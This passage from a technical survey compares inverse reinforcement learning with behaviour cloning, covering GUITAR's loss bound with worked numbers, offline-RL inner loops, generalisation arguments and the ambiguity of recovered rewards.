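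MILO searches over cost functions much as IRL searches over rewards, but its guarantee covers only the policy. Once the policy matches the expert, every cost function gives both the same expected cost, so the last cost function MILO tried may not resemble the expert's.

### Making the inner loop of inverse reinforcement learning cheaper

Standard IRL retrains a policy each time it adjusts the reward. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses an offline reinforcement learning algorithm for this training, which keeps the policy close to the expert's data and so reduces exploration. In its experiments, better offline algorithms also worked better inside IRL, and a strong one matched the expert far more efficiently than earlier methods. The procedure as a whole is still online, though, if the reward update compares the expert with fresh runs of the policy.

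Espinosa Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning Without Compounding Errors*, start training episodes from states in the demonstrations, so that the learner doesn't have to find them by itself. When demonstrations are scarce, their algorithm, GUITAR, also starts from states in suboptimal data. Part of its loss bound is H times the smaller of

ε_Π(1 + √(C₀/N)) and C_B ε_Π(1 + √(C₀/(N + M))).

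N and M are the numbers of expert and suboptimal state-action pairs, respectively. C_B is the largest ratio of the expert's visits to the suboptimal policy's. C₀ grows with the logarithms of the numbers of candidate policies and rewards. ε_Π measures how far the policy class falls short of the best one-step improvements under the least favourable reward.

If C₀ = 100 and N = 25, the expression with expert data alone is 3ε_Π. With unlimited suboptimal data, the other expression falls to C_B ε_Π, so the extra data help if C_B is below 3. If N = 10,000, they help only if C_B is below 1.1.

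The threshold, 1 + √(C₀/N), falls towards 1 as N grows, so with more demonstrations, the suboptimal policy's visits have to match the expert's more closely for its data to help. A separate term, of order H/√N, depends only on the number of expert pairs, so suboptimal data can't reduce it.

GUITAR still runs policies in the environment, and its theorem assumes that the learner can choose the starting states, so a fixed dataset is not enough. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025), which uses a similar condition on the policy class, acknowledges that the condition does not cover cliff-like problems, where no policy can recover from a single mistake.

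### Does imitation need a reward?

Cloning requires fewer assumptions than IRL. The bounds from Foster and colleagues hold for any expert in the policy class, optimal or not, and the learner needs no model of the environment. For softmax experts, Kang and colleagues note that every solution to their offline IRL problem also solves the imitation problem, but not the reverse. They conclude that imitating an expert takes less data and computation with cloning than with IRL.

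Espinosa Dice and colleagues list needing fewer demonstrations among the advantages of IRL. The best support comes from Rajaraman and colleagues, who prove that a learner who knows the transitions can reduce the loss to order SH^(3/2)/N. In the example with ten steps and 20 states, that lowers the number of trajectories needed from 2,000 to about 630. But their algorithm never estimates a reward, so the saving comes from knowing the transitions. The algorithm copies the expert in recorded states and elsewhere chooses actions so that its visits match those in held-out demonstrations.

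A reward can also be simpler than the policy it explains. In a maze, a single reward for reaching the goal may explain a different action in every cell. For deterministic transitions, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that IRL with d reward weights and cloning with d log-linear policy weights both have an error of order d/n, so the method that needs fewer weights is preferable. IRL can therefore have an advantage within a single environment, but their analysis assumes known transitions, which an offline learner has to estimate.

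The usual argument for IRL is that it generalizes. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, calls it more generalizable than cloning because it identifies key features of the expert's trajectories. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) also builds on reusing rewards in new environments. The transfer results showed that this reuse is safe only with suitable coverage and enough information to resolve the remaining ambiguity in the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that the logarithm of a softmax expert's cloned action probabilities is already enough to compare policies in the original environment.

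People can inspect a reward and test it against another demonstrator's behaviour, for example with PIRLO. But Lazzati and colleagues found that with demonstrations from a deterministic expert alone, the rewards one can certify amount to little more than a record of the expert's actions. Inspection is also limited, because feasible rewards can suggest different reasons for the same choice. In the running example, one feasible reward gives 0 to L and 0.3 to R at s, which suggests that the expert sacrifices an immediate gain. A shaped version gives them 1 and 0.8, which suggests that the expert chooses L because it has the higher immediate reward.
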